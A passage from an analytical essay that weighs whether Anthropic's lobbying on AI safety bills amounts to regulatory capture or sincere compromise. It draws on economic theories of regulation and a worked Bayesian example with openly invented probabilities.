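| Staff dissent | Whether employees thought the company was acting responsibly | An end to the race | Lost a researcher and got bad publicity | Its safeguards are among the industry's strongest |
| A pause | Whether frontier development should stop | A halt, usually by treaty | Kept its place near the front; accepted short delays | China would continue |
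| Federal draft | Who could block a dangerous model | Power for the government to act first | Would have escaped some state laws; angered its allies | It was not a finished bill, and its preemption was too broad |
| Protests | Whether it would stop, or warn its customers | A halt, or a warning about extinction | Changed nothing; got bad publicity | No known public reply |
| The MisAnthropic Statement | Its reputation for safety | Public resistance to its power | No visible harm to its share sale | It makes companies compete on safety |

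Anthropic's replies repeatedly rely on predictions about what others would do. It says it could not pause because its rivals would carry on, could not get a stricter bill because other companies would defeat it, and could not support an American halt because China would not join. These claims are plausible but hard to check because they concern things that didn't happen. Anthropic also tended to keep the power to change its mind about its scaling policy and its voluntary delays.

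Most of the cases concern Anthropic's own conduct. A company can race recklessly without trying to influence any law, so Claude 3 and the dropped promise to pause are only indirect evidence about regulatory capture. The best direct evidence comes from Anthropic's lobbying on SB 1047, the state bills and the federal draft, and it is mixed. Anthropic asked California for lighter duties and showed Congress a weak draft, but in Massachusetts it supported a stricter bill than its rivals wanted, as The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported.

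### How capture can produce weak rules

Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his 1971 article. But he did explain how industries come to shape regulation for their own benefit, as he thought they usually do. The few companies in an industry organise because each has a lot at stake, while most of the many voters ignore the issue because each has little at stake. Politicians need money and votes, and the industry can supply both.

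In one of Stigler's examples of regulatory capture, American states protected the railways from competition by setting strict weight limits for trucks. But his reasoning applies equally well to an industry that expects to be regulated whether it wants to be or not. The best outcome available to that industry may be a weak law that satisfies the public and prevents stronger ones.

The tobacco industry got a law like this. In 1964 the Federal Trade Commission decided to require health warnings on cigarette packets and in advertisements. After lobbying by the industry, Congress passed a law in 1965 that required a milder warning on packets only, and barred the commission and the states from requiring one in advertisements until 1969.

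Stigler's claim is too sweeping to settle the case against Anthropic by itself. A ProMarket essay for the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's article praises it but lists overclaiming as the first of five weaknesses. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's more moderate position. Rules that improve health or safety can also protect large companies. Drug approval in the United States is expensive, and established firms can afford it more easily than small innovators. The banking reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their costs drove many small banks out of business. Anyone who found that an AI law helped Anthropic would therefore still have to ask whether it made the public safer.

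Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" explains why a company might want sincere allies. The name comes from laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them for moral reasons, and bootleggers profited when the legal shops closed. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws, and the bootleggers had money to spend on them. *Bootleggers and Baptists* cites examples from as far back as Magna Carta, which gave London's weavers relief through a rule about cloth.

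In the popular charge against Anthropic, safety advocates are the Baptists and Anthropic is the bootlegger. If the company wants weak rules, it is more like a shopkeeper who fears a ban on Sunday liquor sales and offers to support a law requiring a sign about the evils of drink. If the Baptists accept the sign and stop pushing for the ban, the shop stays open on Sundays. Anthropic would similarly benefit if safety advocates accepted a disclosure law and stopped asking for the power to block its models.

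One company can also contain both kinds of people. Evan Hubinger is plainly worried about extinction, and Anthropic's finance staff presumably have other priorities. Karpf believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he says, but puts his commercial ambitions first. On that view, Amodei supports only regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage. He need not be lying, because most people find it easy to believe that what is good for their employer is good for the world.

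Amodei supports Hassabis's idea of an AI regulator like FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers and is funded by them. Such a body could hire people who understand frontier models and write rules faster than Congress can. But the companies it was supposed to restrain would fund it, so even a sincere proposal like this can create an opening for capture. The details of its funding and government supervision would matter a great deal.

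### Three hypotheses about Anthropic's lobbying

- **(a) Heavy rules.** Anthropic seeks costly regulation because it would burden its rivals more.
- **(b) Mild rules.** Anthropic seeks light regulation that it helps to write and that displaces stricter laws.
- **(c) Compromise.** Anthropic sincerely wants strong regulation but asks for what it thinks can pass.

Sacks's charge is the heavy-rules hypothesis. It fits Anthropic's support for chip controls, and perhaps its concern about open models, much better than it fits SB 1047. Opponents of that bill had called it a plot by the big AI companies, but OpenAI, Meta and Google then opposed it, as Astral Codex Ten noted. Their opposition refutes the idea of a joint plot, but it does not clear Anthropic, because rivals would also oppose a law that Anthropic had designed to hurt them. Better evidence in Anthropic's favor is that it declined to support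 the strict version and asked California to lighten it.

The kind of law Anthropic wanted also counts against the heavy-rules hypothesis. Lovely, in *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*, suggests that a licensing system might favour established companies, whereas SB 1047 relied on liability, and Anthropic's proposed amendments relied on it even more. After a catastrophe, victims can collect much more from a rich company than from a start-up that goes bankrupt, so liability would be an odd choice for a large company trying to hold back smaller ones.

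The mild-rules hypothesis explains SB 1047 and the leaked federal draft quite well. Hashim feared that the draft could forestall stronger regulation when Congress seemed open to it, as the 1965 law did for cigarettes. Mowshowitz added that people who circulate a bill expect to compromise from its starting terms. A company that wants a strong law should therefore open by asking for more than it expects to get, but Anthropic's opening position was weaker than its own published framework.

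The compromise hypothesis is Amodei's account, and it explains SB 1047 about as well. It also explains why Anthropic asked for more as the politics changed. For example, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei called for binding rules in June. But he explains some disagreements differently, saying that Anthropic thinks a narrower rule would work better. He admits in the December post that the company is not free of bias. If Anthropic preferred court approval even when a stronger power could pass, the compromise hypothesis would be wrong about that clause, though Anthropic's motive could still be honest.

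### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. Suppose a reader starts out thinking the three hypotheses are equally likely. The reader then learns that Anthropic asked a legislature to soften a safety bill, and estimates how likely this would be under each hypothesis. The probabilities here are invented.

The reader puts the probability of asking for softer rules at 0.2 for a company that wanted heavy rules, because it might still object to a few clauses that hurt it. The probability is 0.6 for a company that wanted mild rules, because it would often ask but might also oppose the bill outright. It is 0.5 for a sincere company, which would ask if it thought the bill was going to fail.

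Dividing each figure by their total, 1.3, gives the new probabilities. The heavy-rules hypothesis, which is Sacks's theory, falls from 33% to about 15%, while the mild-rules hypothesis rises to 46% and the compromise hypothesis to 38%. The request is therefore evidence against Sacks's theory, but it barely helps distinguish a company protecting itself from one trying to pass a law. Safety advocates who treat SB 1047 as proof of bad faith and defenders of Anthropic who treat it as proof of pragmatism are both reading too much into it.

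The reader could then consider two more pieces of evidence, multiplying by a new set of likelihoods each time:

| | Heavy rules | Mild rules | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Likelihood of asking to soften a bill | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| **New probability** | **15%** | **46%** | **38%** |
| Likelihood of supporting the Massachusetts reviews | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
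| **New probability** | **16%** | **24%** | **60%** |
| Likelihood of circulating the October draft | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| **New probability** | **6%** | **51%** | **43%** |

The compromise hypothesis is the most likely after Massachusetts, and mild rules is the most likely again after the federal draft. But if the reader accepts Amodei's explanation that his team made mistakes in a hurry, and raises the last figure in the table's compromise column from 0.2 to 0.3, compromise leads again by 53% to 42%. People who agree about every event can therefore reach different conclusions if they disagree about how often a sincere company would blunder.

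The calculation also treats the events as independent, though they aren't entirely. If the same few lobbyists prefer lighter rules, for example, two requests from them are weaker evidence than two requests from different people. Under most reasonable figures, the heavy-rules hypothesis is a poor general explanation of Anthropic's lobbying on safety laws, but it could still be right about a particular policy such as chip exports.

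### Why critics on both sides don't prove Anthropic right

Sacks thinks Anthropic wants too much regulation, and PauseAI thinks it wants too little. Almost any position between theirs would draw both complaints, so the complaints aren't evidence that the company has got it about right. If one person wants no speed limit on a road and another wants a limit of 20 miles an hour, both will object to a limit of 90, whether or not 90 is safe.

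Attacks from both sides are evidence that a company is sincere only if a sincere company would be more likely to draw them than a self-serving one, and it probably wouldn't be. A self-serving company seeking mild rules would anger accelerationists by asking for any rules and safety advocates by keeping them mild. A sincere company that compromised would anger the same people. If each kind of company had a 90% chance of being attacked from both sides, the attacks wouldn't change the odds that the company is sincere.

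The two complaints can also both be correct. Suppose a federal law required every large developer to be able to recall its models, and overrode state laws on outside evaluation. LeCun could fairly say that it crippled open models, and Calvin could fairly say that it protected Anthropic from stricter states. Anyone who averaged the two complaints would miss that the law was too strict for one kind of company and too lenient for another.

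Attacks from both sides don't show that Anthropic is wrong either, and the critics' motives don't settle whether it is. Sacks is a venture capitalist with an interest in lighter rules, and the Center for AI Safety had its own bill to defend, but either could have a good argument. The only way to find out is to check their arguments against the clauses of the legislation.

### Evidence that would separate self-interest from compromise

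Anthropic could make the compromise hypothesis much more convincing by backing rules that burden it more than its rivals. The disclosure laws it supported don't do that. The Massachusetts reviews come closer, but Anthropic already commissions some outside reviews and might find the new ones easier to arrange than Google would.

The penalties in Anthropic's June framework are another imperfect test. Quartz (2026) reported that they would depend on a company's global annual revenue and rise with repeated violations. Large companies would pay more than small ones, which is evidence against the heavy-rules hypothesis. But Google has far more revenue than Anthropic, so the biggest fine would fall on a competitor.

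A speed limit that binds only the leader would be a better test, provided that Anthropic is the leader. Amodei told Baker that this kind of pacing would hurt the frontier companies' business. If Congress wrote such a rule and Anthropic still supported it when its own next model was clearly ahead, the company would be accepting harm to its business that OpenAI and Google avoided. If it supported the rule only while a rival was ahead, it would be using regulation to catch up, and the mild-rules hypothesis would look too generous to Anthropic.

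Anthropic's political spending is some evidence of sincerity. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) describes a donation to Public First, a group opposing Leading the Future, which planned to spend $125 million that year on candidates who wanted lighter regulation. A company that cared only about minimising its duties could have kept the money and let Leading the Future campaign for lighter rules. But $20 million is about 0.03% of a year's revenue at the August rate, and Anthropic may have thought it worth spending that much to keep safety-minded recruits happy. It would help to know whether the candidates the money supported favoured stricter rules than Anthropic itself proposed.

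Another test is what Anthropic does when a strong bill can pass without its help. Amodei says it softened SB 1047 because the original would have failed. If that was the motive, Anthropic should stop asking for concessions once a bill has the votes, whereas a company that wanted mild rules would push harder because strict ones had become likely. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027 and could push through an AI bill, though the White House may resist it. The threat of a veto would give Anthropic a plausible reason to compromise again, so a bill in a state friendlier to regulation might be a better test.

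Researchers could also compare Anthropic's past requests for changes to bills with the objections of those bills' opponents. If Anthropic asked for a change to win votes, some opponent should have objected to the clause. Researchers could start with its request to narrow SB 1047's whistleblower protections. Letters from Google, Meta or undecided legislators objecting to that clause would support Amodei's account. If nobody else objected to it, Anthropic probably wanted the change for itself.

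Private lobbying records would be better still. Amodei says Anthropic advocates the same positions in private that it publishes. Outsiders could check this against the company's emails to legislators, which Anthropic could publish without waiting for a new law.
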